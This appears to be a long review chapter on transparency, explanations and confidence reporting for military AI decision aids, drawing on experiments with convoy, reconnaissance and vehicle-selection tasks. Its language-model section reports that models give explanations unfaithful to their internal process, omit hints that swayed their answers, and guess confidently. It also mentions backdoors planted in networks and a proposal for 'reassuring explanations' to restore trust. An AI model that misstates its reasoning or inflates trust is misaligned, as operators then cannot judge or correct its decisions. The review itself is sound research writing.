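The Army used RoboLeader, the planning agent for convoys, to test whether showing more of an agent's reasoning is always better. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments, each with 60 people, mostly students in their early twenties. Participants guided a crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone through a simulated city. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from a commander.

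Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour. RoboLeader recommended six route changes per mission, two of which were wrong. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, but the commander's messages sometimes revealed that a hazard had cleared, so the convoy should stay on its route.

Wright and colleagues varied how much RoboLeader told people. One group received only the recommendation, another also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the last received the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second it also showed those on the alternative. The averages over three missions were:

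| Hazards shown on the map | RoboLeader's message | Bad advice accepted (of 6) | Good advice rejected (of 12) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | Recommendation | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Current route only | With reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| Current route only | With reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |
| Both routes | Recommendation | 1.00 | 3.75 | 51.0 |
| Both routes | With reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 51.8 |
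| Both routes | With reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 52.0 |

When people could see hazards only on the current route, those given short reasons for recommendations accepted almost two-thirds fewer bad ones. They also rejected slightly more good ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. Of the eight people who accepted all six bad recommendations, six had received no reasons. A reason such as "dense fog" probably helped because people then knew which of the commander's messages to check.

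Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overwhelmed people or been ambiguous, and their data fit ambiguity better. People who saw the age reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, and they scored higher on questions about what was around them, so they do not seem to have been overloaded. But a four-hour-old report of fog is hard to act on, because the fog may have since lifted or thickened. The experiment therefore shows that one badly chosen detail can do harm, but not that too much information does.

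The trust scores show why designers should not aim for trust itself. In the first experiment, the group that caught the most bad advice trusted RoboLeader least, and significantly less than the group that saw the age, so anyone choosing a display by the questionnaire alone would have picked the wrong one.

In the second experiment, where people could see hazards on both routes, RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference. People given no reasons accepted only one bad recommendation in six, but they also rejected an average of 3.75 good ones, compared with 0.85 in the first experiment. Knowing more about the ground seems to have made them more willing to overrule the agent, whether or not it was right. People given a reason without its age scored an average of 15.7 across all 18 decisions in the first experiment and 13.3 in the second. The two experiments used different people, and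 RoboLeader's explanations were longer in the second, so the extra map information may not account for the whole change.

Wright and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure participants' "complacency potential", which is supposed to predict uncritical use of automation. In the second experiment, people with high scores trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its good advice, which is nearly the opposite of the predicted behavior. This is another reason to be careful about sorting soldiers by questionnaire.

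### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

Australian researchers have since run many similar experiments, some with their country's defence science agency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions. On each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Some of these factors mattered more than others, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. A software aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time.

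Each student used two displays. The plainer one showed how much weight the aid gave to each factor. The fuller one added bar charts of the scores the aid had calculated and the conditions it had counted. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more, but they did not catch more of its mistakes.

Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these effects. Let H be the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and F the share of wrong recommendations that they accept. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

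sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling good advice from bad. A lower c means they are more inclined to agree with whatever the machine recommends.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new display raises H, the share of correct recommendations people accept, from 80 to 88 per cent and leaves F, the share of wrong ones they accept, at 40 per cent. Sensitivity rises from about 1.10 to 1.43, which looks like better judgement, while bias falls from −0.29 to −0.46. If the aid is right in 75 of 100 missions, people now accept 66 correct recommendations instead of 60, but they still accept ten of the 25 wrong ones. The Australian result followed the same pattern, with better sensitivity, more agreement and no change in the number of mistakes caught.

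The value of such a display depends on the job. It would help a logistics officer who has been rejecting good delivery plans, but not a reviewer whose task is to stop bad targets, even though researchers could truthfully report that the display improved accuracy.

The studies that measured all three outcomes disagree about what transparency improves:

| Study and change to the display | Trust | Accepting correct advice | Rejecting wrong advice |
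|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: reasons, projections and uncertainty added | Rose | Improved | Improved |
| Wright and colleagues: reason added, hazards on one route shown | No clear change | No clear change | Improved |
| Wright and colleagues: reason added, hazards on both routes shown | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*: calculations added | Rose | Improved | No change |

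The difference may come from what people had to do to find a mistake. In the planning and convoy tasks, they had information that the agent had not used properly, such as an intelligence report or a commander's message, and they could see from the agent's reasons where it mattered. In the Australian task, all the information was already on the screen, but students could find the aid's mistakes only by comparing its charts with the map and noticing a missing symbol or a wrong figure. Some charts also contained errors that did not affect the recommendation, so finding an error did not show that the recommendation was wrong. The neat bar charts may even have led students to stop looking. This explanation rests on comparing quite different tasks, so it needs a direct test.

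In an earlier Australian experiment, published by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. In two later experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, people with more transparent displays were better at telling the two apart overall, but mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice.

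### What the reviews find

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, shows that the early evidence was already mixed. Showing an agent's reasoning generally helped people perform better, but the highest level of transparency did not always give the best results. Findings differed most on the effects of showing uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing reasoning raised trust and showing uncertainty did not. In an early report of their replication, Stowers and colleagues found that showing uncertainty made the display seem less usable.

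The later literature is more favourable. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency brought a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and better situation awareness. It also made people depend more on the automation. Depending more on a machine that is usually right can raise a person's average accuracy, so the gain in accuracy does not show that people catch more of the machine's errors.

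Experiments from 2025 give less reason for optimism. The one on choosing manoeuvres, described above, found no significant gain in noticing errors. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two more studies with the vehicle-selection task, in which the fuller display made people faster but no more accurate.

When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their work with that task, however, the fuller display improved accuracy, sped up decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. The pooled result deserves more weight than the two studies alone, because a modest effect can easily fail to appear in one sample. But it comes from one research group and one kind of task, and greater accuracy in that task has mostly meant that people accepted more good advice.

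### What the extra information costs

Information takes time to read, and some studies have found the drawback that Chen and colleagues predicted. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, which the Army review describes, people classified targets with the help of software. Showing them the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty in the results improved their classifications and their trust, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

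Mercado and colleagues found neither problem, Stowers and colleagues found only the delay, and the Australian students became faster. The type of information probably explains much of the difference. The Australian bar charts showed the results of arithmetic that the students would otherwise have done in their heads, whereas Helldin's display gave people more to consider before they could decide. A designer who wants to add information without slowing people down should therefore start with work that the machine can do for them.

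Extra information could also distract soldiers from other tasks, such as watching for threats. The convoy experiments tested for this and found little sign of it. In the first, people in all three groups spotted about 45 threats on the camera feeds. Those who received a reason raised 16 false alarms on average, compared with 21 for those who received only a recommendation.

Operators could limit this drawback by asking for details only when they want them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by letting participants switch between the plain and full displays. Participants chose the full display for 41 per cent of missions, and more often for missions they found difficult. They were no more accurate with the choice than with a fixed display.

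The experimenters also varied the stakes of each decision, but this did not affect which display people chose. If soldiers behaved the same way, they would look more closely at hard cases than at dangerous ones, and an easy-looking recommendation to fire on a friendly vehicle might get no extra scrutiny. But the stakes in a laboratory are small, so people may have had little reason to care. Until somebody tests this with real operators, it seems safer for a display to show the key reason automatically whenever a mistake could kill someone.

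### From students to soldiers

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, and most had learned the task that day. In the two convoy experiments, five people fell asleep and had to leave. Soldiers with a real convoy to protect would have more motivation, and months of training might help them recognise which details matter. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with a type of symbol interpreted it much more efficiently than newcomers.

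The few studies of professionals are fairly encouraging. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full simulation of a nuclear power plant. In two of them, the researchers added transparency to small automatic systems, such as controllers and safety interlocks. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures. According to the 2024 Australian study, these and several other realistic experiments with experts, including ship navigators, generally support transparency. However, none of these experts was under fire, and a display is much easier to read in a control room than in a moving vehicle.

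The simulations probably make transparency look better than it would in combat, mainly because the machines were wrong so often. The advice was wrong in a quarter of missions in the Australian study and three-eighths of missions in Mercado's, and a third of RoboLeader's recommendations were wrong. People who often see errors have good reason to read the explanations, but operators tend to stop checking a machine that is almost always right. A display that helps operators catch errors in a two-hour experiment might therefore help less after six months in service.

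The simulations also gave participants ample time and feedback. RoboLeader's convoy stopped while the participant decided whether to accept a new route, so participants could read carefully without putting anyone in danger. The Australian students learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right, which gave them 200 chances to adjust, whereas a targeting officer may get no such feedback.

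Finally, the researchers controlled what information the machine had and what the display showed. When the display listed fog as the reason for RoboLeader's detour, fog was the reason. Software trained on millions of examples may reach a recommendation in a way that can't be summarized in one line, and the explanation it displays may not match how it got there. An operator who checked that explanation carefully could still approve a bad decision.

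## Explanations and statements of confidence

An explanation can help an operator catch a mistake only if it accurately describes what the software did. This accuracy is hard to guarantee for the systems that now label drone footage or help to rank targets, because they learned from examples and have no written rules that a display could show. Researchers have tried to address this by using additional methods to generate explanations, or by omitting the reasons and telling the operator how likely the machine is to be right.

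### Why learned systems cannot simply report their reasons

Early AI programs mostly worked by logical inference, so they could print a trace of the steps that led to an answer, but these traces often failed to satisfy users. Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings is not necessarily an explanation a person can use.

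Neural networks, which are behind most recent progress, have no such trace. A network that labels vehicles starts with a number for the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for each label. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on example images. No step corresponds to a reason such as "it has a turret". Engineers could print the whole calculation, but it would consist of millions of multiplications that a soldier couldn't use.

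A short explanation of a network's output is a simplification produced by a separate method, and it can be wrong even when the output is right. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the output, and plausible if it sounds convincing to the reader. Suppose a network learned from photographs in which most tanks stood in mud, and it now labels a muddy tractor as a tank. "Tracks and a long barrel" would be a plausible explanation, but "mostly the mud" would be the faithful one. An engineer can test which is true by replacing the mud in the image with grass and seeing whether the label changes. Users would probably prefer the explanation about the barrel, so asking them whether an explanation is clear would not settle the question.

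### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA launched its four-year Explainable AI programme in May 2017 to develop systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. The last two goals go well beyond explaining a single answer. Gunning and Aha describe two intended users, an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue and an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

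Eleven teams developed explanation techniques, which DARPA sorted into three strategies. "Deep explanation" changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a part that generates explanations. One idea was to train a second network to write explanations, much as networks write captions for photographs. The second network could easily write plausible text that misrepresents how the first one reached its output, because it learns what a good explanation looks like without having to identify the features the first network used.

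Interpretable models replace the network with something people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules. The model follows these rules to produce its output, so the rules accurately explain how it was reached. Critics usually object that such models are less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph they call notional, meaning it sketches the general pattern rather than plotting measurements.

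"Model induction" treats the system as a black box. Software varies the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For example, the software might cover parts of a picture one at a time and find that the label depends on the lower third, where the mud is. The simple model is an approximation, and one that works for this picture may fail for the next. A team led by the company Charles River Analytics went further by systematically adding and removing whole concepts, measuring the effect of each, and turning the results into a narrative for the user.

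Another team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation. The evaluation plan compared four arrangements: the new system with full explanations, with partial explanations, and with none, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. The design was sensible because an explainable system may also differ in accuracy from the one it replaces. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and comparing it with the standard system shows whether the new system is worth having overall. Researchers were to measure users' satisfaction, their ability to predict what the system would do, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

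The programme had tested its methods on about 12,700 people by July 2021, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by its manager, Turek. About 10,800 took part without supervision, for example through an online marketplace for small jobs. Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

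These conclusions are more modest than the programme's original aims, and the slides give no effect sizes for them. They also suggest that operators might stop reading explanations from a machine that is almost always right because most of the explanations would make no difference.

One of Turek's examples illustrates the difference between understanding a machine and making better decisions with it. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built software that looked for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, and explained each answer by showing similar cases it had learned from. Radiologists who used it could predict the software's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. Predicting the software's answer does not diagnose the patient, but it is useful for calibrating trust, since a radiologist who can do it has a chance of learning where the software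 goes wrong.

Engineers got some of the clearest benefits from explanations. A Berkeley technique compared the parts of an image that led a network to classify it as it did with the evidence the network had used in training, and corrected some of the network's mistakes. Accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures rose from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, which removes about one error in nine. Another tool helped people find "backdoors", which an attacker plants in a network so that a particular pattern makes it fail. Engineers have hours to study an explanation and can test it by changing the input, whereas a crew under attack can do neither. Explanations may therefore build more trust by helping developers fix a system before the military fields it than by appearing on a soldier's screen.

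### When explanations raise trust but not accuracy

The idea that an explanation can raise trust without justification predates DARPA's programme. In 2003 the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues published experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. If the researchers explained why it might err, students trusted and relied on it more, including when this was unwarranted. The explanation was true, but it did not help them judge whether the detector was right about a particular picture. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, compare such explanations to excuses.

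Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 with explanations of individual answers. People judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further, but made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Explanations can make wrong answers persuasive because most wrong answers have at least one decent argument in their favour.

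Not every study finds this. National Intelligence University (2023) reported that experienced professionals were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable, although those who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. When participants could choose how much explanation to receive, they were more accurate whichever level they chose, and they came to dislike the AI less. The Australian students who could switch between displays were no more accurate for having the choice, so the benefit of choosing may depend on expertise or on the task.

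### The reconnaissance robot

An Army-funded experiment gives more detail about when explanations help. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), people searched eight buildings in a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot scanned each building for chemical weapons and gunmen, then reported it as safe or dangerous. The person decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to search the whole town again.

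One version of the robot was always right, and the other occasionally reported a dangerous building as safe because its faulty camera missed gunmen. Some participants received only the robot's finding. Others also received the robot's confidence in that finding, such as 78 per cent, or the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. A companion paper adds a group that received readings from the chemical sensor and camera but not the microphone. The two papers report matching averages for the groups they share, so they amount to one experiment.

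| Robot | Message | Trust (1 to 7) | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Finding only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Reliable | With confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Reliable | With three sensors | 6.57 | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| Faulty | Finding only | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | With two sensors | 4.28 | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Faulty | With three sensors | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
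| Faulty | With confidence | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.1% |

With the reliable robot, explanations had no significant effect on trust or any other measure. Konaev and colleagues cite a similar result with a reconnaissance robot to support their view that reliability may matter more than explanation. That reading is reasonable, but the result was almost inevitable. People who had no explanation already gave the robot 6.39 out of 7, which left little room for improvement, and people have no reason to study the messages of a robot that never errs, whereas real robots do err. The share of missions completed also ranged from 77 per cent to more than 90, a fairly large gap that a larger experiment might have found significant.

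Explanations helped a great deal when the robot was faulty, which is the more realistic case, provided that people could act on them. For example, if the camera detected no gunmen but the microphone had picked up hostile talk, a person could put on the gear. When the explanation gave readings from two sensors, people could not tell when the camera had missed someone. Trust and performance were about the same with that explanation as without it, though it did make people feel they understood the robot better.

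The averages also allow a rough estimate of how people used the advice. The robot was wrong about one time in six. If that rate was the same in every group, people who received only the finding accepted about 78 per cent of the faulty robot's correct reports and 57 per cent of its wrong ones. People who also received the confidence figure accepted about 96 per cent of the correct reports and 28 per cent of the wrong ones. The overall share of reports followed did not differ significantly between the two groups.

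The trust scores are harder to interpret. People who saw the faulty robot's confidence rated its ability at 6.15, almost the same as the 6.18 that others gave to the perfect robot. This is clearly over-trust if it is read as a judgement of the robot's sensors, but it is more defensible as a judgement of the robot and its warnings together, because the warnings let people work around the fault. Seeing only a percentage also made people feel that they understood how the robot reached its decisions, although the percentage did not explain them or identify the faulty part.

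The experiment probably overstates the benefit of the explanations, for two reasons. First, the robot's stated confidence fell when its sensors disagreed, so it reflected the fault the researchers had introduced. A real system with a bad camera might still report high confidence. Second, according to the companion paper, all 18 incomplete records that the researchers excluded came from groups that received explanations. If people who found the messages confusing were more likely to give up, excluding them would make the messages look more effective than they were. Only one participant was serving in the armed forces.

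### What "90 per cent confident" should mean

A machine's confidence is calibrated if the machine is right in about 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence, and likewise for every other figure it reports.

A detector that reports 90 per cent confidence on each of 100 targets but is right on only 70 is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An operator who should fire only when an identification is at least 80 per cent likely to be correct would, trusting the detector, fire at all 100 and hit the wrong thing 30 times. Such a low score is very unlikely to be bad luck, because a detector that was truly right 90 per cent of the time would score about 90, give or take three. With only ten targets, bad luck would be much harder to rule out, because a well-calibrated detector would get seven or fewer right in about 7 per cent of such tests.

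Researchers often use the Brier score to grade confidence figures. For each case, they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the machine was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A perfect score is zero. The overconfident detector scores 0.01 on each of its 70 successes and 0.81 on each of its 30 failures, for an average of 0.25. If it had reported 70 per cent each time, it would have scored 0.21. Engineers can often make this correction by checking past results and relabelling "90" as "70". The detector would still make the same 30 mistakes, but the operator would know to expect them. The correction works only while conditions resemble those in which the engineers made it.

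A detector that reports 80 per cent confidence on every alert and is right 80 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help the operator choose which alerts to check. A second detector might also be right 80 per cent of the time, but report 98 per cent confidence on half of its alerts and 62 per cent on the other half. If both figures are accurate, the operator can focus on checking the less certain half.

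| Detector | Confidence reported | Errors in 100 alerts | Errors found by checking 50 alerts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure every time | 80% on all | 20 | About 10 | 0.16 |
| Figures that vary | 98% on 50, 62% on 50 | 20 | 19 | 0.13 |

An operator who has time to check 50 alerts can only pick at random with the first detector, but with the second can check the 50 doubtful ones and find almost every mistake. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to separate likely successes from likely failures. It may matter more than calibration for a busy crew, because even a badly calibrated detector is helpful if it gives its lowest confidence figures to the alerts most likely to be wrong.

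The operator also needs a confidence figure for the current conditions, because a figure that is right on average can be wrong in every situation the operator meets. The vehicle-labelling aid described earlier was right 90 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent in dust, or 81 per cent overall. If it always reported 81 per cent, it would be calibrated across the whole deployment but underconfident in clear air and badly overconfident in dust.

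### Forecasting performance under given conditions

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme aimed to provide such figures. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced it as a way for systems to continuously assess their own performance as weather or light changed, and report it to human teammates. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, the plan was three years of research followed by one year of demonstrations. The programme is now complete.

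Jiangying Zhou, who managed the DARPA programme, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell people from objects in those conditions with 90 per cent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99 per cent accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. DARPA did not say which to choose, but the second is fairly clearly the better choice despite its shorter record, unless its rainy nights were easier. If the first car was right 900 times in 1,000 and the second made one mistake in 99 attempts, their true accuracies are probably about 88 to 92 per cent and about 94 to nearly 100 per cent respectively. The choice would be much less clear if the second car had made only ten attempts, all of them correct.

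BAE Systems built one of the programme's systems, called MindfuL. Aviation Today (2020) reported the company's description of it as software that could "audit" a machine-learning system and detect when it had entered an environment for which it had no training. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe how the approach worked on a simulated car whose neural network estimated the distance to obstacles:

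1. The engineers generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, night and other conditions, and trained the network on half of them.
2. They measured the network's errors and grouped similar patterns of activity inside it into "strategies".
3. Another model learned which conditions went with which errors and strategies. It might find, for example, that the network tended to misjudge distances in the dark.
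4. During a drive, the software identified the current conditions and forecast how well the network would perform. If the forecast fell short of the operator's requirements, it could suggest an alternative.

The strategies provide an extra check on the network's answers. If a dark scene produces a pattern of activity that the network normally shows only in sunshine, something is probably wrong, even if the answer looks reasonable.

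*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists the four measures on which DARPA asked its contractors to grade their systems: coverage (whether the system captures everything that affects its competence), correctness (whether it correctly identifies the effect of each influence), fidelity (whether it predicts its performance accurately) and reliability (whether it maintains the level it states). Planer and Sierchio report more than 95 per cent for coverage. In their results, correctness was 90 per cent when the software had to name the one strategy the network would use, and 100 per cent when it could give a range of likely strategies. Fidelity was 80 per cent when the software used simple summaries of the conditions and 99 per cent when it used all the detail it had learned.

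The highest scores therefore came from an easier question or from a description that may be too complicated for a driver to use. The contractor also evaluated its own system, using simulated images. Simulated rain varies only in the ways the programmers thought of, and a battlefield would add smoke, camouflage and deception. Software can detect that a scene is unlike its training data, but it has no record of its performance in such scenes on which to base a forecast. It should then report that it has no basis for a confidence figure.

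Planer and Sierchio did not test whether such forecasts help people. Israelsen and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Colorado, tested a related method, in which a robot simulates its task many times before starting and compares the results with a standard that the user sets. In their study, 255 people supervised a delivery robot that had to avoid a pursuer. They could approve or cancel each trip, with a heavy penalty for approving one that ended in capture. Those who received reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the robot's planning completed more deliveries than the other groups. They trusted the robot only slightly more than the others did, which seems right for a robot with a difficult job.

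In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 participants guided a robot across a map with hidden craters and could drive it themselves or let it drive. Before some trips, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The software based this report on 100 simulated runs for some participants and picked it at random for others.

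Accurate reports significantly reduced failures compared with no report, while trust scores hardly changed. Participants also abandoned more missions, perhaps because the report showed them how hard the task was. But people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, taking the controls when the robot reported low confidence and handing them over when it reported high confidence. They had little way to tell a real forecast from a random one. Stating confidence therefore shifts responsibility for calibration from the operator to the engineers who produce the figure.

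A robot that simulates its own task relies on its own model of the world. If that model doesn't include enemy ambushes, none of the simulated runs will include one, and the robot will report high confidence on the most dangerous road in the area. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, since the robot would need the knowledge it lacks to detect the gap. They suggest checking forecasts against real outcomes and having the robot reassess itself when events during a mission are very unlikely according to its model. They have worked out detailed methods for two of the five kinds of self-assessment in their framework. The other three cover the quality of the robot's model, its fit with the user's intent and its past experience, and include those that would matter most in an ambush.

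### Language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of anything, with no extra effort from the user. This makes the difference between faithful and plausible explanations more important, even though it seems to solve the problem that DARPA set in 2017. The model writes by repeatedly calculating what text should come next, and if a user asks for its reasons, it produces them in the same way. The reasons may reflect the calculation behind the original answer, but nothing in the process guarantees that they do.

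In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was correct and the explanation was plausible, but the explanation did not match the process the researchers had observed.

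Newer "reasoning" models write out their working before they answer, but this working can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so an operator could not use length or detail as a sign that the reasoning was complete. In a targeting cell, a similar hint might be an analyst's note that the commander already suspects a certain building.

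The evaluation organisation METR argued later that year that such results make written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. When METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the text almost always showed that it had used them. So written reasoning is better evidence about long calculations, such as a fuel plan with many stages, than about a quick judgement that a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested in both studies, and the proportions may have changed in either direction.

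Even unfaithful explanations affect what people believe. In a 2025 paper, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were correct. With the model's normal explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to different answers, and rewrote the explanations to express that confidence, which the usual wording had not conveyed. People's estimates became more accurate, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

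In another 2025 experiment, with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both its correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model also supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A source gives people something outside the model to check, as the microphone did for the people working with the faulty robot. In an intelligence report, a link to the original image would probably be safer than more explanation.

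Training partly explains the confident style. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 20 per cent sure gains a fifth of a point on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. The paper proposes announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses four points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 80 per cent sure, because at 80 per cent the expected gain and loss are both 0.8 points. A military buyer could set the penalty according to the harm a wrong answer would do in the job at hand.

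Other researchers want software to fit its explanations to the operator's state of mind. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would estimate workload, stress and emotion from brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. It would give short summaries to people who are overloaded and more detail to those with time to read it. This is a sensible response to Turek's finding that interpreting explanations can hinder performance, though the proposal is conceptual and the paper includes no experiment. But one of the system's rules is to respond to poor AI performance with corrective, fallback "or reassuring explanations to recover trust". A correction or a fallback plan would help the operator, but reassurance, if it worked, would raise trust just when the AI's poor performance was a reason to lower it.

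## Communication in both directions and repair after errors

Explanations and confidence figures give the operator information from the machine. But the operator often has information the machine lacks, such as what a patrol reported ten minutes ago or why the commander wants a certain hill. If the machine cannot accept this information, it will plan without it. Communication also matters after the machine makes a mistake, when the operator has to decide whether to keep relying on it and its designers have to decide what information it should give about the error.

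### Removing a constraint from a plan

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives an example in which one of an agent's three constraints no longer matters. In an invented version of that example, software plans a supply run by an uncrewed truck. The truck must arrive within 75 minutes (x), keep at least 20 per cent of its battery charge (y), and avoid a valley where an enemy jammer could cut its data link (z).

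| Route | Journey time | Charge left | Enters the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge road | 70 minutes | 22% | No |
| Forest track | 50 minutes | 15% | No |
| Valley road | 35 minutes | 55% | Yes |

The software recommends the ridge road, the only route that meets all three constraints, and lists each constraint with its source. The operator sees that the report of the jammer dates from last night. The operator knows that artillery destroyed the jammer this morning and removes the constraint based on that report. The software then recommends the valley road, which now qualifies and is twice as fast.

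If the operator could only have accepted or rejected the plan, a rejection would have left the software with no route that met all the constraints and no way to tell which constraint to drop. It might have offered the forest track, which would have left the truck short of charge.

Operators can also correct a factual error, for example when the software has classed a squad under fire as resting. Or they can state their intent. "The platoon needs ammunition before it attacks" is more useful than an order to take a particular road, because the software can still act on it if the road is blocked.

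An operator's correction can also be wrong, for example if there is a second jammer. In the second convoy experiment with RoboLeader, people often overruled good advice, and a channel for corrections would have passed on many of those errors. Designers can limit the damage if the software shows what would happen if the correction were wrong and restores the removed constraint after a set time. A single operator should probably not be able to remove some constraints, such as a list of protected buildings.

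### The two-way SAT model

The original SAT model covers only what a machine should show its operator. In 2018 the Army review extended it so that the person also shares goals, reasoning and expectations with the machine. Both should know which tasks belong to the person, which to the machine, and which need both. The simulated supply robot supported a small part of this exchange. Its display showed what it had inferred about the squad's actions, but its teammates could not yet change its priorities.

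The reviewers call the extended model Dynamic SAT because a change in one part of a plan alters the rest. In their example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign. Choosing the tree first determines which obstacles matter and what the vehicle should expect. If something blocks the way, the forecast changes, and the vehicle can use what it has learned to choose a better route to the sign. If it then gets stuck in mud, it makes a new plan because its forecast was wrong. A human teammate can step in at any stage to change the goal, question the reasoning or correct the forecast.

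The experiments in the review did not test this proposal. Participants could choose between an agent's plans but could not edit its assumptions. The version of IMPACT built for trained military operators also lets them revise the constraints and ask for the reasons behind a plan.

The reviewers expect two-way communication to prevent information overload, since people could tell the machine what they need. When the machine gives its recommendation may also matter. The review cites a study of flight-planning software in which 36 per cent of people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the problem themselves went on to choose it. The Air Force scientists likewise report that software works better when it criticises a plan the person has already made.

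### A synthetic pilot in a human crew

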